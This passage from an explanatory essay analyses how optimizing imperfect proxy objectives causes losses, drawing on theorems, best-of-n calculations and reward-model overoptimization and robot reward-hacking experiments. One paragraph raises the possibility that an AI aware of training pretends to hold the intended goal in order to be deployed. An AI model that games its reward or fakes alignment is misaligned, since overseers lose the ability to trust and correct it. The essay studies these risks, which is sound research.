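For each option x, the part in curly brackets adds how far x falls short of the best option and how much the proxy underrates x. The minimum of this sum over all options is small if there is at least one good option that the proxy does not underrate by much. The last part is the largest overestimate of any option, so it is small only if the proxy does not overrate any option by much.

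To prove the bound, we add the two square brackets inside the curly ones, which gives u(s*) − v(x). This sum is smallest at the agent's choice p, because p maximizes v. The ideal loss, u(s*) − u(p), equals this minimum, u(s*) − v(p), plus the overestimate of p, v(p) − u(p). The overestimate of p cannot exceed the largest overestimate of any option.

Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 plans, the best of which is worth 100 points. One proxy gives the correct score to a plan worth 99 but scores each of the other 999 plans 50 points too low. Its average error is almost 50 points, but the agent picks the plan worth 99, so people lose only 1 point. Another proxy scores 999 plans correctly but gives a worthless plan a score of 101. Its average error is only about 0.1 points, but the agent picks the worthless plan and people lose all 100 points.

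Buckman and colleagues studied agents that must use a fixed set of recorded experience to choose a policy, a rule for how to act. A simple algorithm estimates how well each policy would do and picks the one with the highest estimate. They argue that this algorithm will usually do about as badly as the bound allows. There are far more possible policies than data points, so the algorithm will overestimate some policies and is likely to choose one of those. Good policies are rare, so the chosen one is probably bad. They note that researchers have often observed overestimation on standard benchmarks, usually together with poor performance.

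Buckman and colleagues' remedy is pessimism, which means lowering each estimate in proportion to its uncertainty. Suppose the recorded data determine the value of the best policy to within 2 points, while the estimate for the least familiar policy could be off by 60. Without pessimism, they can guarantee only that the loss stays below 2 + 60 = 62. Full pessimism removes the second term and doubles the first, so the limit falls to 4. The agent then needs an accurate estimate for only one good policy. Their experiments in a small gridworld and four simplified video games agreed with the analysis. The method works only if the unreliable estimates can be identified, and a designer who is confident in the wrong objective would see no reason to apply a penalty.

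### A slightly misplaced peak

If true utility has a smooth peak and the proxy's peak is nearby, the loss is even smaller than the 2ε bound suggests. Let δ be the small shift from the true peak to the proxy's peak, with one number for each feature. Utility is flat at the very top, so the loss depends on how sharply it curves downward:

ideal loss ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

The matrix H gives the curvature of true utility in each direction. With a single feature, the loss is ½Hδ², so halving the shift δ divides the loss by four.

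The loss depends on the direction of the shift as well as its size. Suppose an agent mixes a medicine and chooses its dose and sweetness. If the curvature is 200 for dose and 2 for sweetness, a shift of 0.1 in the dose reduces utility by 1, and the same shift in sweetness reduces it by 0.01.

The comparison reverses if we hold the proxy's error constant instead of the shift. Suppose the proxy wrongly adds g to the score for each extra unit of a feature. The peak then moves by g/H, and the loss is g²/(2H). With g = 1, the dose moves by 0.005 for a loss of 0.0025, while the sweetness moves by 0.5 for a loss of 0.25. The agent does more harm in the direction where true utility is flatter because it moves much further that way.

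Neth's example of happiness and beauty behaves the same way. With a budget of 20 and a proxy that counts happiness double, the agent spends 13.3 on happiness instead of 10. The formula gives a loss of 0.16, close to the exact figure of 0.17.

This reasoning supports Grace's intuition that small errors have small effects, but it assumes that the proxy has no higher peak elsewhere. If there is one, an agent that searches widely enough will go there, and the shape of true utility near its peak will no longer matter.

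### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers usually measure error as an average over examples, which can be low even when the error on a few examples is large. If a proxy has an average error of e over N equally weighted outcomes, its total error is N × e. In the worst case, all of that error falls on the outcome the agent chooses and the one it should have chosen, so the ideal loss can be as large as N × e. With a million outcomes and utilities between 0 and 1, an average error of slightly more than a millionth is enough for the agent to choose an outcome with utility 0 when one with utility 1 was available.

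The average error does become informative if it is low enough. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) defines a distance between reward functions, called EPIC, and proves that the regret from optimizing the wrong function tends to zero as the distance does. Regret here is the ideal loss over a whole course of action. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and larger ones in which reward cannot change abruptly. But a developer cannot tell from this limit alone whether a particular small distance is safe.

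Ruling out abrupt changes helps less in worlds with more dimensions. Suppose the gap between proxy and true utility reaches 1 somewhere and never changes by more than 10 per unit of distance. In a one-dimensional world of length 1, the gap exceeds one half across at least a tenth of the world, unless it peaks close to an edge. A few dozen random tests would almost certainly find this region. In ten dimensions, the region where the gap exceeds one half can be as small as one part in four trillion.

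Collecting more examples of the same kind makes the proxy more accurate in familiar situations, but optimization leads to unfamiliar ones, as it did in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator. The proxy therefore fails because it doesn't generalize. An approximation does little harm if it remains roughly right in the situations that optimization produces.

### Testing an agent before letting it loose

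*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines which tests of closeness to human values are strict enough to exclude disastrous objectives. In the paper's model, researchers train an agent, check that its values pass such a test, and then let it optimize the world. These researchers have an advantage over real ones, because training guarantees that the agent's values satisfy the test.

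The model represents optimization as a change in probabilities. The world starts with a probability for each state, and an optimizer with power k turns these into new probabilities. Cross and colleagues require four things of an optimizer:

- With no power, it leaves the probabilities as they were.
- More power never lowers the expected score on the agent's objective.
- As power grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states with close to the highest score.
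- As power grows without limit, the expected score approaches the highest score.

The last two conditions are equivalent when scores are bounded, as they are in all of Cross and colleagues' results.

One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies the starting probability of each state x by e^(k·v(x)), where v(x) is the state's score and k is the optimizer's power, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. At low power it slightly favours states with higher scores, and at high power it almost always picks the highest-scoring state.

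An objective is η-catastrophic if, for every starting distribution and every optimizer, expected true utility ends up at or below η as power grows without limit. The ideal loss is then at least the highest attainable utility minus η. An objective is catastrophic, without the η, if it takes true utility down to its lowest possible value. This definition is strict, because an objective does not count if even one optimizer avoids the bad outcome. For example, if a wonderful state and a terrible one tie for the top score, some optimizers will choose the wonderful one, so the objective is not catastrophic, though it may well lead to disaster.

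### A railway junction

In the simplest version of the model, the world has finitely many states, and human and agent values both lie between 0 and 1. An objective passes the test if the two sets of values disagree on at most a fraction β of the states. If humans give no state a value of 1, a catastrophic objective can pass whenever β allows even one disagreement. One such objective matches human values everywhere except in the worst state, which it gives a value of 1. The agent then values that state most, and a sufficiently powerful optimizer will bring it about.

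Cross and colleagues illustrate this with two trains approaching a junction where an agent controls two switches. People value the state where both trains go straight at 0.9, the state where only the second train turns at 0.7, the state where only the first turns at 0.4, and the state where both turn and crash at 0. The agent's values are the same for the first three states, but it values the crash at 1. The table shows the expected human value for a Boltzmann optimizer that starts with all four states equally likely.

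| Power k | Agent optimizes its own values | Agent optimizes human values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.90 |

The agent's mistake does little harm at low power. At k = 1, the agent makes states only slightly more or less likely, and being right about three of them nearly makes up for being wrong about the fourth. At k = 50, the agent crashes the trains more than 99% of the time.

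With four states, the test excludes this agent if it allows disagreement on less than a quarter of them. Each additional switch doubles the number of states, so 20 switches give over a million. To exclude the same agent then, the test could not allow disagreement on even one state in a million.

A catastrophic objective needs more errors if people regard some states as perfect, because the agent cannot give any state a value above 1. The objective must therefore demote every perfect state as well as promote the worst one. If 10,000 states out of a million are perfect, that takes 10,001 errors, provided that human values take at least three different levels. The number is this high only because the model defines catastrophe strictly. A single error can make the worst state tie with the perfect ones, and the outcome then depends on how the agent breaks ties.

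### Thin spikes

A real test would tolerate small disagreements in value and sample some states rather than check them all, and the second version of the model allows for both. A state of the world is now a point in an n-dimensional box, which could represent the positions of a fixed number of atoms. Human and agent values vary continuously with the state, and each covers the whole range from 0 to 1. The agent passes the test if, for a state drawn at random from some spread-out distribution, the probability that the two values differ by more than a tolerance α is less than β.

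For every human value function, and for every α and β above zero, Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic objective passes this test. Their construction has three steps:

1. Trim human values so that none is very close to 0 or 1. This changes no value by more than half of α.
2. Add a narrow spike that rises to 1 at the state people consider worst, and another that falls to 0 somewhere else, so that the objective again covers the full range.
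3. Make both spikes so narrow that the test samples them with a probability of less than β.

The worst state is now the only one with a score of 1. As optimization power grows, probability concentrates on that state, and expected human value falls to 0.

For example, suppose the world is a line from 0 to 1 and human value equals position, so the worst state is 0. With α = 0.1, the trimmed values run from 0.05 to 0.95. Let the upward spike at 0 have a width of 0.001 and the downward spike at the midpoint a width of 0.002. A state drawn uniformly at random from the line then has a 0.3% chance of falling within a spike, and the average error is about 0.0035. A fully optimizing agent still brings human value to 0, when 1 was possible.

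A thousand random tests would probably hit one of these spikes. But if both were a million times narrower, a million tests would have a 99.7% chance of missing both. Always checking the single worst state helps only a little. The agent then has to agree with the researchers about that state, but a spike right next to it can still bring human value arbitrarily close to zero.

Since human value stays between 0 and 1 throughout, this loss is bounded, but it is also total.

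A narrower spike takes more optimization power to find. In the example, a Boltzmann optimizer that starts from an even distribution is more likely than not to end up in the harmful spike once k exceeds about 180. If the spike is a million times narrower, the threshold rises to about 480. At least for this kind of optimizer, a modest increase in power is therefore enough to offset a large decrease in the spike's width.

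*Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* distinguishes the weaker claim that every misspecified goal has some dangerous amount of optimization power from the stronger claim that a single amount is dangerous for every misspecified goal. Ever narrower spikes support only the weaker claim, because each spike has its own threshold and any given amount of power is too low for spikes that are narrow enough.

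### The right features in the wrong proportions

In the third version of the model, the agent's objective includes every feature that people care about. Like true utility, it rises whenever any feature rises, but it may trade features off at different rates. Neth had argued that omitting features, the problem Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied, is only one way for a proxy to fail, and this version examines another.

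Such an agent at least ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no feature can rise unless another falls. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the feasible states are bounded, there is an η-catastrophic objective of this kind exactly when some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less. The worst state on the frontier therefore determines how large the loss can be. No feasible state improves on a frontier state in one feature without being worse in another, so it is possible to design an objective of this kind that has that frontier state as its unique optimum.

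In their example, an agent runs a restaurant kitchen and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients cost more, so higher satisfaction means fewer meals. For some objectives that reward both, the best plan is still to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely.

The frontier's lowest point depends on which states are feasible. If the agent could maximize every feature at once, all such objectives would lead to the same state and nothing would be lost. A total catastrophe is possible only if the feasible region contains a state that, compared with each other feasible state, is better on at least one feature and worse on at least one. Cross and colleagues consider such regions possible but "not terribly natural". Neth's region of happiness and beauty is not one of them, because its worst state is (0, 0), and an agent that wants more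 of both goods will always leave it.

The worst state on Neth's frontier has no beauty, so the theorem allows a loss as large as leaving beauty out of the objective would cause. But a weighted-sum objective has to be very wrong for optimizing it to lead to that state. The table gives the ideal loss when the proxy counts happiness w times as much as beauty, while people value both equally.

| Proxy | Budget 20 | Budget 1,000 | Budget 1,000,000 |
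|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1.1 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| w = 2 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| w = 10 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| w = 100 | 2.40 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Beauty left out | 2.40 | 7.97 | 17.93 |

For any fixed weight, the loss stops growing, because the agent gives beauty a fixed share of the budget rather than just the minimum. To do as much harm as leaving beauty out, a proxy would have to weight happiness 19 times as heavily as beauty at a budget of 20, and 999,999 times as heavily at a budget of a million.

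So valuing satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy, as in Grace's example, is probably harmless if both have diminishing returns. If value is linear, the loss is a small share of the total, as with the reversed values of happiness and beauty. The theorem's worst cases come from objectives with much more extreme trade-offs, or with trade-offs that change abruptly near one particular state.

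### How likely a disastrous objective is

One could object that no realistic training process would produce the spikes. Cross and colleagues agree that their construction is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to serve people well. Their theorems show only that catastrophic objectives exist. To say how likely training is to produce one, we would need a prior, meaning a probability for each objective that training might produce.

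A prior that favours simplicity would be the natural choice, since machine-learning systems tend to learn simple functions, but simplicity depends on the language used to describe a function. Theorists usually measure it by the length of the shortest program that computes the function on a universal Turing machine, an idealized general-purpose computer. They can make the prior probability of any function as high or as low as they like by choosing a suitable machine. Cross and colleagues conclude that a result would require a stronger assumption about which machine corresponds to real training.

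This explains why a theorem about all possible objectives cannot supply the probability, but it does not make spikes more likely in the systems people actually train. *Formalizing the fragility of values* takes the middle position that a non-trivial fraction of the approximations that would actually end up in an AI system would be catastrophic and a non-trivial fraction would be good. It states this as a belief and gives no estimate to support it.

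The evidence from image models is mixed. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of a trained network, they often get noise and meaningless fine patterns. Classifiers also mislabel photographs after tiny, deliberately chosen changes. In both cases, a targeted search finds overestimates that ordinary tests miss. By contrast, the face at the centre of a face generator's distribution looks ordinary, but the generator imitates its examples instead of searching for the most face-like image possible. Grace's analogy is therefore more reassuring about AI systems that imitate human behaviour than about systems that search for the highest score on a learned measure.

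An error can be disastrous even if it doesn't fall on the worst state, where Cross and colleagues put it to produce the largest possible loss. If only one outcome in a thousand is worth having, and the proxy greatly overrates one outcome at random, there is a 99.9% chance that the agent will pursue something of little worth. Buckman and colleagues expected results near their worst case for this reason. Under these conditions, whether the loss is large depends mostly on whether the proxy greatly overrates any outcome the agent can reach.

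Combining several objectives can remove errors that they do not share. For example, a hundred objectives might each be nearly right but have a spike in a different place. Where one has its spike at a worthless state, the other 99 give that state a score near zero, so the average is only a few hundredths and an agent optimizing the average has no reason to go there. A group of agents with slightly different values might achieve something similar if they bargained and acted on a combined objective. Averaging does not help with errors that all the objectives share, and systems trained on the same data by the same methods may share many.

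All of these bounds assume that the trained objective is close to ours by some measure. Grace points out that it might not be if an AI system understood that it was in training and pretended to have the intended goal so that people would deploy it. Training would then reward the pretence, and the real objective could be almost anything. Her argument that learned values are probably close to ours applies only if developers avoid creating such a system.

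## Selecting hard on a noisy measure

The worst-case bounds for nearly right objectives depend on the largest error an agent could find. If errors are instead scattered at random across the options, we can calculate how much people lose on average, which depends mainly on how common extreme errors are.

Let V be an option's true utility and E the error, so that the proxy scores the option at V + E. Suppose for now that E is independent of V. The agent optimizes harder by choosing the top scorer from a larger pool of options. AI developers do this in best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes n replies to the same question, a reward model trained on human preferences scores each one, and the developers keep the reply with the highest score.

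### Bell-curve errors

Suppose V and E both follow bell curves centred on zero, so that zero is the utility of an average option. The expected true utility of an option that scores x is then

x × var(V) / [var(V) + var(E)]

where var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Call the fraction k. To derive the formula, consider V − k(V + E), the part of true utility that the score does not account for. Its covariance with the score is var(V) − k[var(V) + var(E)], which is zero. For bell curves, zero covariance means independence, so this part averages zero at every score, and V averages k times the score.

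If V and E both have a variance of 1, k is one half. The table gives the averages for best-of-n.

| Options (n) | Winner's score | Winner's true utility | Highest true utility in the pool | Ideal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 | 1.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 | 1.42 |

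True utility keeps rising as the agent selects harder. Half of the winner's score is error, but people still get 71% of the highest true utility in the pool. This share equals the correlation between score and true utility, which is the square root of k, and it is the same for every n. The ideal loss is the other 29%, so it grows without limit as the highest true utility grows, but very slowly.

The gap between the winner's score and its true utility is an example of the optimizer's curse, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named in 2006. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest is likely to be too high, because upward errors help an estimate win. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares best-of-n to an auction in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and pays too much.

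The disappointment caused by the optimizer's curse is different from the loss. With 100 options, the winner's true utility is on average 1.77 below its score, but only 0.73 below the true utility of the best option. Multiplying every score by the same k removes the disappointment without changing the choice. When some scores are noisier than others, k differs between options, and the adjustment can change the choice. Suppose one plan scores 10 with k = 0.5, and another, measured more carefully, scores 7 with k = 0.8. Their expected true utilities are 5 and 5.6, so the second plan is the better choice.

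### Heavy-tailed errors

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Formally, that chance multiplied by e^(tx) grows without limit for every positive t. Incomes and financial returns are familiar examples.

Suppose half of a model's replies are useful, with V = 1, and half are useless, with V = 0. To score above a threshold t, a useless reply needs an error above t, while a useful one needs an error above only t − 1. The mix of useful and useless replies at the top of the ranking depends on how much rarer errors above t are than errors above t − 1.

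If errors follow a bell curve with variance 0.75, a reply that scores above 3 is 39 times as likely to be useful as useless, and one that scores above 5 is about 500 times as likely. A useless reply needs a larger error than a useful one to reach the same score, and at extreme scores such errors are so rare that the score is excellent evidence of quality.

Now suppose that the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. These errors also have a variance of 0.75. Their average is 1.5 instead of zero, but that raises all scores equally and doesn't affect the ranking. At a threshold of 3, useless replies pass with probability 1/27 and useful ones with probability 1/8, so 77% of those that pass are useful. At a threshold of 100, the probabilities are 1/100³ and 1/99³, which are almost equal, so only 51% of those that pass are useful.

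The chance that best-of-n returns a useful reply, which is also its expected true utility, therefore changes as follows:

| Replies (n) | Bell-curve errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 1,000,000 | over 0.99 | 0.51 |

Someone who tested only five replies would prefer the heavy-tailed measure. But with a million replies, the winner scores about 136 on average, and about half a point of that comes from true utility.

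Exponential errors lie on the boundary between the two cases. With the same variance, 76% of the top replies are useful at every threshold above 1, so further selection neither helps nor harms. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that exponential errors produce this plateau when true utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With power-law errors like those in the table, they find that true utility rises, falls sharply and ends at its starting value.

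Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa described the heavy-tailed case in 2023, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove it for a wide range of distributions. As the threshold t rises, the expected true utility of options that score above t returns to the average over all options, provided that:

- V and E are independent.
- V has a finite average.
- E is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is extreme, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it.
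- E has a sufficiently heavier tail than V. For some p above 1, t^p times the chance that V exceeds t becomes negligible compared with the chance that E exceeds t.

An option can pass a very high threshold because its true utility is extreme, because its error is extreme, or because both are fairly large. Under these conditions, an extreme error is by far the most likely reason. Such an error is enough on its own, so whether an option's true utility is slightly above or below average barely affects its chance of passing. The options that pass therefore have about the same average true utility as the options overall.

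Kwa and colleagues prove that expected true utility instead grows without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent and true utility has no upper limit. Their proof requires a condition slightly stronger than light tails. Normally distributed errors meet it, but exponentially distributed errors do not. They also show that the problem with heavy-tailed errors can persist despite a penalty for moving away from the original model.

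Which tail is heavier matters because true utility may be heavy-tailed too. If a few uses of resources are worth far more than all others, as Moorhouse and MacAskill think likely, an extreme score might reflect extreme value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when true utility and the errors both follow power laws and true utility has the heavier tail, score and true utility become almost perfectly correlated among the top options. When the errors have the heavier tail, the correlation turns negative, but this may take extreme selection. In one of their examples, the correlation is negative only when the agent keeps fewer than about one option in four million.

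### When errors depend on true utility

Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true utility, but selecting on the proxy still achieves nothing. True utility follows a bell curve with variance 1. Options with a true utility between −1 and 1 have errors that follow a bell curve with variance 4, and the proxy scores all other options correctly. An extremely high score is much more likely to come from a mediocre option with a large error than from an excellent one, so expected true utility returns to zero.

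In that example, true utility returns to the average, as it does with independent heavy-tailed errors. It can fall below the average if errors tend to be larger for worse options. Majka and El-Mhamdi generalize the bell-curve formula to errors that have a covariance c with true utility. At high scores, the expected true utility of options scoring above x is about

x × [var(V) + c] / [var(V) + var(E) + 2c]

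They consider only errors with a smaller variance than true utility, for which this fraction is always positive. When the errors have a larger variance, the fraction can be negative. If var(V) = 1, var(E) = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so options with scores around 100 have an average true utility of about −25. The loss then grows in proportion to the score, even though no error is heavy-tailed.

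Competition for resources can produce such a covariance. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender system, the options with the most revenue also had the least community well-being, so the proxy overrated the worst options most.

With heavy-tailed errors, selection can do harm through a dependence between error and true utility even when their covariance is zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same small variance at every level of true utility, but have slightly heavier tails for worse options. As selection becomes stricter, expected true utility falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a milder case, in which true utility cannot fall below zero and large errors occur mostly when it is low. Stricter selection then drives expected true utility toward zero. This happens faster when the errors have a lighter tail, so a lighter tail isn't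 always safer.

### The baseline for whole futures

With independent errors, hard selection leaves people with the average option at worst, however heavy the tails of the errors. In the example of useful and useless replies, extreme selection gives the same result as picking a reply at random. The ideal loss is about one half, because a sizable pool almost certainly contains a useful reply, but people are no worse off than if the developer had generated a single reply.

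If the options are whole futures, the harm depends on what an average future is like under the starting distribution, the probabilities that an optimizer shifts in the model of Cross and colleagues. If this distribution describes what would probably happen if people carried on without the agent, a return to its average would leave them with the prospects they had anyway, and the actual loss would be roughly zero.

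Suppose instead that the distribution covers every possible arrangement of matter equally. Almost none of these arrangements contains anyone who could enjoy it, so their average value is about that of an empty universe. An agent that searched this space using value estimates with heavy-tailed errors would produce the worthless future that Yudkowsky predicted, even if its objective omitted no component of human value.

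An agent would more plausibly search the plans it could carry out. Many of these could involve taking control of resources that people now use, so the average plan might be worse than leaving things alone. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's model of five independent factors, an agent with a perfect measure and a large enough pool could achieve a value above 0.48, but one whose measure had heavy-tailed errors would end up near the average of 0.03. That could be better or worse than the world the agent started from.

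### Overoptimization in language models

Researchers can't observe what people truly value, so most experiments use a second AI system as a stand-in. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton established this method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They treated the scores of one fixed reward model, the "gold" model, as the truth. They used it instead of human annotators to label which of two replies was better, and trained proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against the proxies and recorded the gold model's scores for its replies.

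They measured optimization by KL divergence, which is how far the language model's probabilities have moved from their original values. For best-of-n it is conventionally ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 for n = 100 and 8.0 for n = 8,192. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In both formulas the gold score rises, peaks and then falls. If the formulas held that far, the gain would return to zero at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and 7.4 times for reinforcement learning, and further optimization would make the replies worse than the original model's. Best-of-n approaches this point slowly as n grows. If the peak came at n = 100, the gain would reach zero at an n of about five million.

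The bell-curve model explains why the gain in these curves at first rises in proportion to d, because the highest of n draws from a bell curve grows roughly with the square root of ln n. The model does not explain the later fall, because true utility keeps rising when the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

Khalaf and colleagues claim that for best-of-n and similar methods, any true reward that is bounded and never negative either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point as optimization increases. This needs a further assumption. Suppose the only good replies are those that score between the median and the 90th percentile, and those in the top 0.1%. The chance of getting a good reply is 40% with one sample, 61% with three, 5% with fifty and nearly 100% with ten thousand, so true reward has two turning points. Seeing true reward rise or fall therefore does not prove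 that it would keep doing so with more optimization.

### More data, model size and robot control

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer models and varied the amount of preference data. They treated the scores of a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts.

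The peak gain in true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the preference labels contained no noise. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and for the smallest proxy the two fits were statistically indistinguishable. Linear and square-root growth fitted much worse. The peaks slightly overstate what a developer could achieve, because Aouad and colleagues chose the best n using the true reward, which a developer could not do.

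They derive this slow growth from a model in which true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, a fraction p of replies relevant to any one prompt, and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Past a certain K, more optimization cannot raise this limit, because the comparisons contain no further information about which reply is best. If every reply is relevant (p = 1), 600 comparisons put that point at a K of about 7, which corresponds to choosing among about 3,300 replies. With 300,000 comparisons, it is at a K of about 13, or 1.6 million replies. Having 500 times as much data makes it useful to choose among about 500 times as many replies, but raises the highest possible gain by only 37%.

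KL divergence, which measures how far a model has moved from its original version, is not a reliable guide to how much harm optimization has done. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports on language models trained by reinforcement learning with an objective that doesn't keep them close to their original versions. Models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters moved steadily away without immediately collapsing, but a model with 2.8 billion parameters was severely overoptimized at similar KL divergences.

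Researchers can add errors to a robot simulation and compare the result with an accurate score. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a robot-control model propose up to 75 short sequences of movements at each step. A simulator predicted the outcome of each sequence, scored it for safety and progress, and chose the best. They then made the simulator inaccurate by adding random errors of around 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects, or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

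Across all 60 tasks, choosing from 75 candidates instead of taking the first still helped:

| | One candidate | 75, inaccurate simulator | 75, accurate simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Safety rule broken | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

The errors removed about half of the possible improvement in safe completion and four fifths of the reduction in safety violations. On some tasks, results got much worse with more candidates. The robot's success rate at handing over a soda fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75, and its violations when placing a banana rose from 40% with 5 candidates to 80% with 50. Khattar and colleagues chose these tasks because they showed the effect, and each percentage is based on ten attempts, so the results show that such reversals happen but not how common they are.

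Khattar and colleagues also tried a stricter safety rule, which allowed only movements that the noisy simulator predicted to be safe. The number of unsafe choices still rose, from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The larger pool contained more dangerous movements that looked both safe and effective.

### Whether real errors have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random text, and the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores mostly followed a bell curve, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous.

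Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so they also searched for the highest-scoring text they could find. The best result scored 2.24, while the language model's own text averaged 0.33, but the model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Making the model produce that text 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The same KL divergence would be enough to pick the best of about 1.7 million ordinary replies. If the scores had been heavy-tailed enough for the catastrophic case, text that scored this high would have been much easier to reach.

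These tests measure scores rather than errors. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed errors could produce them only if true utility were also heavy-tailed and the two cancelled out. However, Kwa and colleagues did not search every possible text. Light-tailed, independent errors also should not cause the fall in Gao and colleagues' curves. Kwa and colleagues think the errors most likely depend on true utility, because text that exploits a reward model may also have features people dislike. They also suggest that a better search might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments might have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

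Reward models for text may not be representative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that systems which change their own environment are more likely to have heavy-tailed errors, because feedback can amplify a small mistake. They simulated a recommender whose designers underestimated how addictive its content was. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. The version that scored highest on the measure gave users a satisfaction of 986, while the best version would have given them 56,539, so users lost 98% of the attainable value. The errors appeared to be heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive rather than compelling because it is so simple.

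The measured curves are even less informative about agents that control large resources. In the language-model experiments, the worst outcome is a bad reply, because each system chooses among texts that an ordinary model might write. The experiments therefore can't show whether the loss would grow with the resources an agent controls. They also can't detect errors that the gold model shares with the proxy, because they treat the gold model as the truth. With 8,192 replies, researchers would usually miss an error that affects one reply in a million, and they would need about 500 times as many replies to see the reversal that El-Mhamdi and Hoang found when selecting one option from four million.

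## Fuzzy objectives that mix several candidate values

Designers who suspect an error in their best description of human values can give an agent several descriptions instead of one. In 2019 Armstrong proposed an AI whose objective permanently mixes the candidates, so that it would drive none of them to zero. Dai replied that such an AI could waste much of the universe on values people don't hold. Who is right depends mainly on how each value grows with resources, but also on whether people have real values for the agent to miss. Armstrong denies that they do.

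### From uncertainty to fuzziness

Armstrong first presented his idea as a way of handling uncertainty. He wrote the objective as W + Δ, where W is the designers' best attempt at describing true utility and Δ describes how W might be wrong. In his example, a robot crossing a room loses 1 point for each turn it takes to reach a goal and 100 points for running over a baby. With only these penalties, it steers around the baby but crushes some vases that people also value.

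Suppose the robot instead learns that people value about one object in six, at a tenth of the baby's value. It then takes a nine-turn route that crushes two unknown objects, with an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3. The robot can also allow for people's overconfidence. If their estimate of how many objects matter rises from one in twelve to one in nine to one in six, the robot can project the trend to one in three and take a longer route that crushes only one object.

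Evidence reduces this kind of uncertainty, and Dai suspected that the safety would disappear along with it. An agent that is cautious because it does not know what people want has no reason for caution once it thinks it knows. Armstrong replied that "fuzziness" better described what he meant, because even complete knowledge would not remove it.

*Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata* compares fuzziness to the boundary of a concept. When engineers train a network to recognize dogs, their choice of network size and training photographs affects how tightly the boundary fits the examples. An AI that extends human preferences to unfamiliar situations also has to draw boundaries, and people have often never considered where those boundaries should go.

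A person's simulated views on population ethics might split 45% for the total view, 15% for the average view and 40% for a compromise. Designers could round this result, mix the three views using those weights, weight them equally, or use a smooth minimum, which gives the most weight to whichever view scores lowest. Armstrong considers all of these valid because nobody has defined a rule for such cases.

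He also gives several reasons for choosing a mix. Designers might think it is the right way to resolve conflicts between values, or that letting the AI resolve them is too dangerous. They might also use it only to protect against Goodhart's law, without believing that the person's values are really mixed. Designers who think the mix is right expect no loss from optimizing it, while those who use it only for protection expect some loss in exchange.

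### Dai's objection and Armstrong's replies

Dai asked whether the agent would ever resolve the fuzziness. If not, he expected it to waste resources "optimizing for values that we might have but actually don't", which would be an astronomical loss by the standard of our real values. He also asked whether people were supposed to shut the agent down eventually and build a better one.

Armstrong said the fuzziness would never fully go away. He meant the proposal to stop optimization from ending in disaster, and he was working on other ways to construct people's actual values.

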